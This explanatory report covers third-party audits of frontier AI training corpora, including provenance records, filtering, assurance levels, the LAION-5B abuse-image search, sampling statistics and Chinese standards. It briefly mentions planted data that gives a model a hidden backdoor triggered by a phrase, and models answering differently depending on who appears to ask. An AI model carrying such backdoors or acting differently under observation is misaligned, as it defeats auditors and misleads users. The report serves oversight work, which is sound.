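# What a meaningful third-party audit of a frontier training corpus would involve

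## Training corpora, third-party audits and the questions an audit must answer

A training corpus is all the data a developer uses to train an AI model. For large language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, it includes trillions of words of web text and much smaller sets of tasks and ratings that people or other models produce for training. A model gets its knowledge and many of its habits from this data, including some habits its developer did not intend. In a third-party audit of a corpus, an independent body with access to non-public information checks the developer's claims about where the data came from, what it contains and whether the model learned from it.

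Outsiders may want a training corpus audited because it may hold material that is illegal to possess, or instructions for making a weapon. Someone may also have planted text in it to give the model a hidden behaviour, or its balance of sources may tilt the model's political and moral leanings. Testing the finished model catches only some of these problems, because a tester will miss a behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase if they don't know the phrase. A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which the non-profit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied the apparent identity of the person asking. The effects were small on average, but answers to apparent employees of AI labs tended to be more cautious. A stored dataset stays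 the same whoever examines it, which is one argument for examining the data as well as the model.

No public account yet shows a third party fully auditing a leading model's training corpus. Researchers, courts and regulators have each done parts of such an audit, mostly on other kinds of data or for other purposes.

### What a corpus contains

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the error. Tokens are words or fragments of words, averaging about three quarters of an English word. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 85,000 years to read that much text.

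Most pretraining text comes from the web. Developers run their own crawlers or download snapshots from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages. They add licensed material (news archives, books, code), data from their own users where the terms allow it, and synthetic data, which a model has written or rewritten. An auditor would find different records for each kind. A crawled page has an address and a date, and a licensed archive has a contract. Privacy duties limit who may read users' private conversations with a chatbot. An auditor could trace synthetic text only to the prompt and the model that produced it, if the developer recorded them.

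Post-training then turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Developers show the model demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. They collect preference labels, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers, and train the model to produce answers of the preferred kind. They also set reinforcement learning tasks, in which the model attempts a problem, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training usually takes far less data than pretraining, but it directly affects how the model behaves towards its users. Much of the data used in reinforcement learning is created during training, because it consists of the model's own attempts and their scores. An auditor would therefore need the tasks, the grading programs and the saved attempts.

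### From web page to model

A page from the open web goes through several steps before it reaches the model, and any of them can alter or discard it. One such page might be a gardening forum thread in which users compare slug killers and, halfway down, a chemist explains how a banned pesticide attacks the nervous system.

A crawler, a program that finds pages by following links, downloads the page and stores it with its address and the time. An extraction program then strips out menus, advertisements and formatting to leave plain text. One extractor may keep the whole thread and another only the opening post, in which case the chemist's reply is lost before any filtering.

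Other sites copy forum threads, so the developer next removes duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a different one. Matching hashes therefore show that two files are identical without anyone reading them, but they don't show what the files mean. Near-copies take more work. A common method is to break each page into short overlapping runs of words, then divide the number of runs that two pages share by the number that appear in either. If the result passes a threshold the developer has set, it keeps only one of the pages.

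Next, simple filtering rules discard pages that are very short or full of repeated lines. A classifier, a small model that sorts text, scores the remaining pages for quality, often by how closely they resemble examples the developer considers good. Other filters screen for pornography, personal data or hazardous science. This process could keep the slug thread as practical advice, reject it as idle chat, or remove it because one reply triggered a chemistry filter.

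The developer combines the remaining text into a mixture and decides how often the model will see each source. Suppose forum text makes up 1% of the stored tokens, and the developer shows it to the model four times while showing everything else once. Forum text then supplies 4 of every 103 tokens in training, or about 3.9%. Software packs the tokens into sequences, shuffles them and feeds them to the model. Many developers save a more selective mixture for the last part of pretraining. At some point, a model may also have rewritten the thread as questions and answers. A rewritten version of the chemist's reply can then enter the corpus without a web address, even if a filter removed the original.

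An auditor who asks for "the training data" could therefore receive any of three quite different things:

- the raw corpus, as crawlers and suppliers delivered it;
- the filtered corpus, as it stood after extraction, deduplication and filtering;
- the corpus as actually trained on, meaning the exact sequence of tokens, with its repeats and its order.

Even if a developer hands over the filtered corpus in good faith, the auditor would not know from it that the model saw forum text four times. The raw corpus alone would make a carefully filtered model look dangerous. The auditor has to compare the raw and filtered versions to find out what the filters removed, which is impossible if the developer has deleted the raw pages. A provenance record links the versions by logging where each piece of data came from, when, and what the developer did to it.

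### What the auditor is looking for

Dangerous content is material that is illegal to hold, such as images of child sexual abuse, or that teaches a model to help cause serious harm, such as a protocol for making a virus spread more easily. An auditor with enough expertise can mostly judge it item by item. Borderline cases will be common, because much hazardous knowledge is also ordinary science. For example, the chemist's reply about the pesticide is standard toxicology.

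Data poisoning is harder to detect. An attacker adds material to the training data to change how the model behaves, often to create a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears. The poisoned documents may look harmless, or like ordinary web junk, to anyone who does not know the trigger. If there are only a few, an auditor reading a random sample will probably not see any.

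Value-relevant skew is an imbalance across a corpus that shifts a model's values, loyalties or political leanings, so an auditor cannot detect it from a single document. Forty editorials from one side for every one from the other might cause it, and so might a quality classifier that happens to favour the prose of a certain kind of outlet, even if nobody intended the skew. To find it, an auditor has to measure proportions in the data the model actually trained on, after mixing weights are applied. The auditor also needs a standard for what a balanced corpus would look like, and people disagree about that for reasons that access to the data cannot settle.

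### Three questions for any audit

Whatever the auditor is looking for, the audit has to establish whether the data examined is the data the model was trained on, what it contains, and how the developer chose it.

An auditor can easily overlook the question of whether the dataset presented is the one used in training. A developer could, by mistake or on purpose, present a clean dataset that omits one supplier's archive or a small post-training set added in the final week. If the developer published a hash of the dataset in advance, known as a commitment, an auditor can later confirm that the files are the same ones, but not that the training run used those files and no others. Auditors of companies face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they must confirm that the company has disclosed everything relevant, including every system and every training run. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues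 (2026) call this the completeness problem in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

A frontier training corpus is too large for anyone to read, so auditors must sample it or search it with software. Two numbers describe how well a search works. Recall is the share of the items sought that the search finds, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. In a hypothetical corpus of 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous, a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would find 95,000 of the dangerous documents and miss 5,000. It would also flag about 100 million harmless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged documents would be dangerous, and an auditor could not check them all by hand. A developer that used the same classifier as a filter would have to delete the 100 million harmless documents too, or raise the threshold for flagging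 and miss more of the dangerous ones. A claim that a developer "filtered out" a kind of content means little without both numbers, and measuring recall requires an independent way of knowing what the filter missed.

A developer chooses training data by deciding which sites to block, which examples of good prose to train the quality classifier on, how heavily to weight each source and what instructions to give the people who label preferences. Disclosure laws in California and the European Union require public summaries of training data, but these cover such decisions only in outline. The decisions are also hard to infer from the data itself. If a corpus contains little text from one country, the cause could be a licensing dispute, a language detector with a high error rate or a deliberate choice, and an auditor would have to look at internal documents and talk to the engineers to find out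 which.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving the auditor nothing. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. He also argued that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. For a corpus, that would mean people who have built crawlers, filters and reward systems, most of whom presumably work for the developers. Close contact with staff carries its own risk. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called that arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

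### Audits and levels of assurance

People use "audit" loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats auditing, evaluating and verifying as closely related forms of third-party assessment. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing more strictly. A third party must rigorously check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and conduct by the standards that apply to them. The auditor must have "deep, secure access" to information that the company does not publish. They define "frontier" systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Under this definition, neither a researcher who probes a public chatbot nor a company that reviews its own data is conducting an audit.

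The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below. The table shows what each level typically includes for training data and the paper's January 2026 estimates of when audits at that level would be feasible.

| Level | Duration | Access to training data | Estimated readiness |
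|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | None listed; the company makes attestations about its training processes | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Subsets of the training data, and samples of training logs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | The training data, with cryptographic evidence behind the logs and compute records | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
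| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Ability to inspect the training data, with tamper-evident logging across the company's infrastructure | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

At AAL-1, an auditor takes most of what the developer states at face value. The auditor could report that the developer says it filtered its corpus, and could test whether the model still gives dangerous answers, but could not determine what the corpus contains.

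AAL-2 would give the auditor some real data, decision records and interviews with staff, enough to begin answering the questions of content and choice. But Brundage and colleagues state that auditors at this level assume that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Those are large assumptions for a corpus. A developer that picks the subset itself can leave out a supplier it would rather not discuss, and even a fair subset may miss a handful of poisoned documents. The auditor could then be wrong about the model even if it was right about all the data it read. The paper calls this an abstraction error, which means treating a part as if it could stand for the whole.

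AAL-3 is the first level at which the auditor is listed as receiving training data, rather than just "subsets" of it, along with technical evidence, such as a "proof of training", that bears on whether the model learned from that data. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even if the company is trying to cheat. In January 2026, the paper described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. Its cost estimates, which it labels very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, around $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

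The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. If every company followed that advice, most auditors would see no training data and the rest would see only portions of it. The levels are a proposal, and those above the lowest have had little use in practice. Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so have an interest in the field's growth. That is no reason to doubt the paper's description of what each level would leave unexamined, because the description is unflattering to the audits these organisations can carry out today.

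The usual objection to deeper access is confidentiality. The paper treats this as a serious concern and lists proprietary training data among the assets that a leak could damage. It describes practices from other industries, such as mergers, where companies let a "clean team" read sensitive files in an isolated environment and keep that team out of commercial decisions. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the paper recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

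### The White House accord

External audits of frontier developers became a political commitment in the United States on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.

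Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that those controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them, and an independent board committee should oversee the arrangement. Mascellino's description of the four layers does not mention training data, and it mentions training only as a period when companies monitor the model. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

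It also set no dates. The White House published dates on 3 December, in commitments agreed at a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each of the six companies is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

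The accord also does not settle who may do the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap she describes matters a great deal for training data. A company could hire an auditor by 31 December, agree on a few weeks of testing through the model's public interface plus a written statement about its training processes, and plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

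The accord does give external auditors one basis for examining training data. They are supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, and a filter that removes hazardous biology from the pretraining text is a control against biological risk. If a company relies on such a filter, an auditor would have good grounds to ask for the filter's recall and for enough of the raw and filtered data to measure it.

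## LAION-5B: what outsiders found when a dataset was open

Outsiders have already searched some very large training datasets, because their builders published them. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The German non-profit LAION released it for research in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

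LAION-5B is a list of image addresses with accompanying text, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to fetch the images separately. LAION took the addresses from Common Crawl, along with the alt text that websites attach to images for people who cannot see them, and used a model to discard pairs in which the text and the image did not match. It also published several scores for each entry, including a classifier's estimate of how likely the image was to be "unsafe", which mostly meant pornographic.

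Some users of the dataset had suspected for years that a few of its links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In the United States, searching for or viewing such images is a federal crime, and most research institutions have no exemption. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) provided the first systematic count. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, designed the search so that his team never had to look at an image.

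### A search without looking

The search relied on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images. PhotoDNA gives each picture a perceptual hash, a code based on its visual pattern, and compares it with the codes of images that child-protection organisations have already identified. An ordinary hash changes completely when someone resizes a picture or saves it again, but a perceptual hash stays nearly the same. In an interview published as *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel explained that his team sent PhotoDNA only web addresses. The service fetched and checked the pictures itself, so Stanford never held them.

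Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted about five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion entries would have taken about 37 years, so he began with the images LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe and entries whose captions contained suspicious keywords.

When PhotoDNA reported a match, the team sent the web address to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose analysts may legally view such material. The analysts removed false matches and marked cases where they could not judge a person's age.

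Thiel's team then used the confirmed matches to search more widely. An image model can represent a picture as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pictures with similar content get similar numbers. LAION had published embeddings for its images. For each confirmed image, the team looked up the entries with the closest embeddings, its "nearest neighbours", and sent those to PhotoDNA too. The Canadian confirmation had to come first because a wrongly matched photograph, such as the toaster in Thiel's example, would have led the search to irrelevant images.

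MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reported the counts for one segment of the dataset. PhotoDNA first matched 27 images to known abuse images. A search for their nearest neighbours found 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of those. This raised the segment's total from 27 matches to 115, although more than 95% of the online candidates did not match. The 88 new matches included only 43 distinct images, some repeated up to eight times, and a model is more likely to reproduce a picture that appears repeatedly in its training data.

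PhotoDNA cannot recognise an abuse image that nobody has reported. To look for unreported images, the team ran those without a match through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and passed the addresses of the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre. Finally, they compared exact hashes stored with the dataset against a database from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. An exact hash misses any altered copy, but comparing two lists of hashes is fast and works even when a link has gone dead.

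Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

### Why the true number is probably higher

Thiel's report calls its count "inherently a significant undercount", and each step of the search could miss images. The hash databases contain only material that someone has already reported. LAION's classifier gave some abuse images low scores, so the first stage passed over them. About 30% of the links the team checked were dead, and Thiel expected abuse images to disappear faster than other pictures because hosts take them down. A developer who downloaded the pictures in 2022 could have trained on images that nobody could retrieve a year later. Thiel told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the dataset held two to five times as much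 as he had found.

That guess is the nearest thing to a recall figure for the search, because Thiel had no independent way to find the total.

He suspected that image generators trained on private datasets had the same problem to varying degrees. Outsiders could check LAION-5B only because LAION had published it.

### LAION's cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset when the study came out and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) describes comparing hashes of the dataset's links and images with 16.2 million hashes of known material. The Canadian centre supplied 14 million of these, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied the rest. Thiel provided a further list. LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported, without having to open any of them.

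LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and says it refutes claims that the dataset held many thousands of such links. LAION counted links to material that its partners had listed by July 2024, and many of those links were probably dead, so 2,236 is an upper bound on the working links to listed material. But LAION compared exact hashes, so it would have missed known images that a website had resized, along with every abuse image that nobody had reported. The figure is therefore closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on how much illegal material the dataset contained.

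The same exercise showed how well the "unsafe" scores identified known material. LAION compared hashes across the whole dataset, whatever the score, and found that the overwhelming majority of matches had scored above 0.99. Most of what Thiel found had scored above 0.9, but this is weaker evidence because he had looked mainly at high-scoring images. A filter set at 0.95 would have caught most of the known material, but it would have missed 92 lower-scoring samples whose hashes Thiel gave LAION.

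LAION used that threshold in one of the two versions it released, removing entries that scored above 0.95 if their text also contained suspicious keywords. This removed about 65 million entries, or some 29,000 for every link on the hash lists. The stricter version has a threshold of 0.45 and leaves out about 176 million entries.

Deleting so much also made the results safer to publish. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions to get a directory of abuse images. This risk had made Thiel doubt that anyone could clean the dataset at all. The illegal links are hard to pick out among tens of millions of other deletions. An auditor who found instructions for a weapon in a private corpus would have a similar problem reporting exactly where they were.

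LAION also complained that it had learned of the study from the press, one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. A developer and an auditor could agree in advance on who hears of illegal material first and how quickly.

Thiel thought LAION could have avoided most of this. Before release, it had filtered the dataset with a model and its own list of keywords, but some of the keywords, such as "underaged", are legal terms that an image model is unlikely to have learned. He argued that if LAION had consulted a child-safety organisation, it could have removed all the known material while building the dataset.

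### What a random sample of CommonPool showed

Hash matching needs a catalogue of what to look for, and nobody has one for all the CVs and passport scans on the web. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) therefore studied a sample of DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion links to images with captions that, like LAION-5B, was drawn from Common Crawl. In April 2025 they downloaded the small version offered by the dataset's creators, a random selection of 12.8 million entries (0.1% of the whole), and found credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates.

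To count CVs, the researchers used software to extract the text from every image, then searched it for words such as "resume". This produced 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The researchers looked through these and kept 805 that were legible and did not obviously belong to an invented person. They then searched for each person online and counted 168 of the CVs as real, because each shared at least three details, such as a job title or graduation year, with a public profile or news article.

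The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 confirmed CVs scale up to an estimated 168,000 in the whole, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for CVs that the word search missed or people with no public profile. A search of the captions found about 14,000 more possible CVs, too many for the team to annotate. The researchers therefore present even their range as a lower bound.

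They also tested one of CommonPool's safeguards. Its creators had run a face detector on the images so the download program could blur the faces, and had measured the detector's recall at about 91%. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. Rekognition found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none. The researchers checked these by eye and saw real human faces in 854, while the rest were drawings or mistakes. At that rate, the blurring missed faces in 100 to 119 million images across the dataset, and images that both detectors missed would add to the total. An auditor could test a developer's filter for hazardous text in the same way, by running a second filter on a sample and having experts read only the documents where the two disagree.

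Random sampling works well for finding content that is fairly common. If Thiel had examined a random 0.1% of LAION-5B, he could have expected to find about three of the 3,226 suspected images he identified. Documents an attacker has planted can be even rarer.

Links had gone dead in CommonPool too, where 21.4% of the sampled links failed to download. An auditor inside a company could avoid this problem by working from the files the company used, if it had kept them.

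### Searching trillions of words

Open text corpora are easier to study because they contain the words themselves instead of links. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the training data for its Olmo models, including Dolma 3, a corpus of trillions of tokens. Scanning that much text for every query would be too slow, so researchers build an index once and search that.

The simplest kind of index lists the documents in which each word appears, like the index of a book. Elazar and colleagues used a commercial search engine, ElasticSearch, to build one for 35 terabytes of text in *What's In My Big Data?*. Such an index is about twice the size of the text, according to *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

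Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, used a suffix array, which is good at finding exact phrases of any length. Take the text "the cat saw the dog". Start at each word in turn, read to the end, and sort the five results alphabetically:

| Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 2 | cat saw the dog |
| 5 | dog |
| 3 | saw the dog |
| 1 | the cat saw the dog |
| 4 | the dog |

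The left-hand column is the suffix array. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, as with "the" in the last two rows. To find them, a program looks at the middle row, checks whether the phrase comes before or after it alphabetically, and repeats this on the half that remains. About 40 steps are enough for a trillion tokens. The number of rows that begin with the phrase is the number of times it occurs in the corpus.

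Infini-gram's index uses 7 bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the array. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens, including an earlier version of Dolma. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, their program counted a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average. At 7 bytes per token, a corpus of 20 trillion tokens would need about 140 terabytes of disk, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. Xu and colleagues built a compressed index that is only 44% the size of the text, but retrieving a document from it can take several seconds.

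The Allen Institute also uses infini-gram in OLMoTrace, a tool that finds training documents containing the same long runs of words as a model's answer. A match shows that the words were in the corpus, but not that the model learned them from that document.

Xu and colleagues used their index to look for test questions in training data, since a model that has seen a test in advance will get a misleadingly high score. They cut each question into overlapping fragments of 50 characters and counted it as contaminated if at least 80% of the fragments appeared somewhere in the corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte web corpus, they found that 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, were contaminated. The corpus also contained the correct answers to most of the contaminated questions from all the tests combined.

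Xu and colleagues warn that this kind of search is sensitive to capital letters and may miss text with minor differences. It would not find a paraphrase, a translation or a version that a model had rewritten. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that also finds phrases in which words have been added, left out or replaced with related ones. The number of variants grows exponentially with the length of the phrase, so the program builds them word by word and drops any beginning that never occurs in the corpus. It can search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, and it found contaminated test questions that earlier tools had missed. Looser matching also returns text that means something else. On the program's similarity scale, where identical phrases score 1, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62.

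With either kind of search, the auditor has to know what to type. An auditor can easily look up the name of a nerve agent or a sentence from a known weapons manual, but no list of phrases will cover every document that could help someone grow a pathogen. Finding those documents regardless of their wording requires running a model over the whole corpus.

### The cost of a full scan

By a standard estimate, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each weight the model uses for that token. Two of the six are for predicting the next token, and the other four are for working out how to adjust the weights. Processing a token without training takes only the first two. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

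The table compares that with the cost of reading the same 20 trillion tokens once. The prices are rough and assume a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour.

| Task | Operations | Share of training | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan with a 100-million-parameter classifier | 4 × 10²¹ | 0.02% | $7,000 |
| Scan with an 8-billion-parameter language model | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.3% | $560,000 |
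| The training run | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 100% | $42 million |

The share of training compute needed to read the corpus is the size of the reading model divided by three times the active size of the trained model. It doesn't depend on the number of tokens, as long as the model trained on the whole corpus. Scanning the raw corpus as well would take more compute. If the raw text were ten times as long, the larger reading model would use about 13% as much compute as the training run, and the small classifier still less than 0.2%. An auditor could also run the classifier on everything and the larger model only on the 1% of text that looked most suspicious. For the 20 trillion tokens, that would take about 0.03% of the training compute.

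Even the full scan with the larger model costs about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for the most basic kind of frontier audit. If the developer provides access, an auditor can therefore afford the computing needed to have software read every document in a training corpus.

### The limits of human review

Checking what the software finds is much harder to scale. In the earlier hypothetical corpus of 10 billion documents, the classifier flagged about 100 million harmless ones. Reading them at one minute each would take more than 800 person-years, assuming reviewers work 2,000 hours a year. A larger model could do most of the sorting, but people would still have to check how often it was wrong, and few people are qualified to judge a virology protocol.

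Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit covered millions of samples rather than billions partly because it relied on manual inspection. The law also restricts who can review CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation can view and hold the material because of an agreement with British prosecutors. 404 Media reported that two Purdue University researchers may do so because local police have deputised them, and that they must work in a secure law-enforcement facility.

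An auditor can estimate how many of the flagged documents are actually dangerous by reviewing a random sample of them. Measuring what the classifier missed takes far more reading, because the missed documents are scattered among everything it passed. In the hypothetical corpus, it missed 5,000 dangerous documents and passed about 9.9 billion harmless ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 2 million passed documents, on average, to find one that was dangerous. At a minute each, that would take more than 16 years of full-time work.

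## China's sampling rule for training data

People can read only a tiny part of a training corpus, so what they can conclude about the rest depends on how many items they read and how they chose them. China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets numbers for such sampling. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public, covering both pretraining and post-training data.

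### Samples, filters and pass rates

Before collecting data from a source, which can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, a developer must examine a random sample from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer must sample the data again and leave the source out of training if the share is above 5%. The second sample can catch a supplier whose delivered data is worse than its preview. The developer must then filter all the data before training, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.

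Annotated data, such as labelled answers to prompts, has its own rules. If the labels teach a model to perform tasks, staff must check a sample from every batch by hand. They redo a batch if they find inaccurate content and discard it if they find illegal and unhealthy content. If the labels are meant to make the model safer, at least one reviewer must approve every item. No one may both label and review within the same task.

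Appendix B of the standard describes how to test whether a developer has complied. Its main numbers come from an earlier document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in February 2024.

| | TC260, 2024 | GB/T 45654, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items people read | At least 4,000 from the whole corpus | At least 4,000 for each type of data, such as text or images |
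| Pass rate for those items | 96% | 96% |
| Items that keywords and classifiers check | At least 10% of the whole corpus | At least 10% of each type of data |
| Pass rate for those items | 98% | 98% |
| Status of the numbers | Requirements for a safety assessment | Reference methods in an appendix |

For a developer that trains on text, images, audio and video, the newer standard calls for people to check 16,000 items instead of 4,000. But the numbers now appear in an appendix labelled "for reference", and the "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory.

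A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, *Security Specification for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training and Fine-tuning Data* (2025), covers only training data. It repeats the 4,000-item and 10% sampling requirements and adds a check on provenance records. The assessor draws at least 1,000 items from each type of source and checks their metadata. An earlier draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), required only 100. The metadata should include the address of a web page, the names of an outside dataset and its supplier, or, for an item from a user, the name of the service and the user's identifier. The final version also recommends screening for poisoned data, but makes this optional in the assessment.

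### What 4,000 items can reveal

Suppose that a share p of a corpus is bad and an auditor draws n items at random. Each item has a probability of 1 − p of being harmless, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad item is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Multiplying the probabilities this way works because removing a few thousand items barely changes a corpus of billions. The table shows the result for a sample of 4,000.

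| Share of corpus that is bad | Bad documents in 10 billion | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.4% |

The third row shows the earlier hypothetical corpus, which has 100,000 dangerous documents among 10 billion. An auditor who read 4,000 of its documents would have a 96% chance of finding no dangerous ones.

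The same formula shows what an auditor may conclude after finding nothing. The usual approach is to look for the share of bad items at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The answer is about

p = 3/n

For a sample of 4,000 items, the limit is 0.075%, or 7.5 million documents in a corpus of 10 billion. The corpus may contain no bad documents, but the sample cannot rule out 7.5 million of them at the 95% confidence level. For 99% confidence, the auditor would replace the 3 with 4.6, which raises the limit to 11.5 million.

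Neither formula depends on the size of the corpus, so a sample of 4,000 measures the share of bad items as precisely in 10 billion documents as in 10 million. The same share of the larger corpus is a thousand times as many documents, though. Reading 4,000 items at a minute each takes about 67 hours. Lowering the limit to one in a million would mean reading 3 million items, which would take about 25 person-years. A few hundred documents planted by an attacker among 10 billion would still be rarer than one in a million.

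With a 96% pass rate under China's rule, a developer may have 160 bad items in its sample of 4,000. The same share of a 10-billion-document corpus is 400 million documents. When a sample contains bad items, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of bad items in the sample and n is the sample size. Here it is 0.6 percentage points, so a sample with 160 bad items is consistent with a true share between 3.4% and 4.6%. A corpus with 3.5% bad content would pass about 96% of the time, and one with 5% would pass less than 1% of the time. The test is good at distinguishing those two corpora, but an auditor looking for weapons instructions would consider both heavily contaminated.

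The check on personal information is much stricter. In a sample of 4,000 items from all the training data, every item that contains personal information must be covered by the person's consent or another legal basis. If 0.1% of a corpus failed that condition, the developer would fail the check 98% of the time. Names and contact details are common on the web, so most developers presumably rely on the other legal bases.

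GB/T 45654 sets no sample size for the 5% limit on each source, although the size greatly affects whether a bad source passes. If 8% of a site's pages are bad, a developer that checks 20 pages and accepts up to one bad page will admit the site about half the time. A developer that checks 1,000 pages and accepts up to 50 bad ones will admit it less than once in a thousand attempts.

The result also depends on what the developer counts as a source. If the developer treats a whole Common Crawl snapshot as a single open dataset, a site full of banned material barely changes the average over billions of pages. The companion standard makes such grouping hard to avoid. Read literally, it requires every source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, which limits each type to 100 sources, far fewer than the millions of domains in a large web crawl.

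### Strata and repeated documents

A simple random sample will contain little from a small part of the corpus, even if that part is the most worrying. If 1% of the documents in a corpus come from chemistry sites, a sample of 4,000 will include about 40 of them. If all 40 are harmless, the auditor can conclude only that fewer than about 7% of the chemistry documents are harmful.

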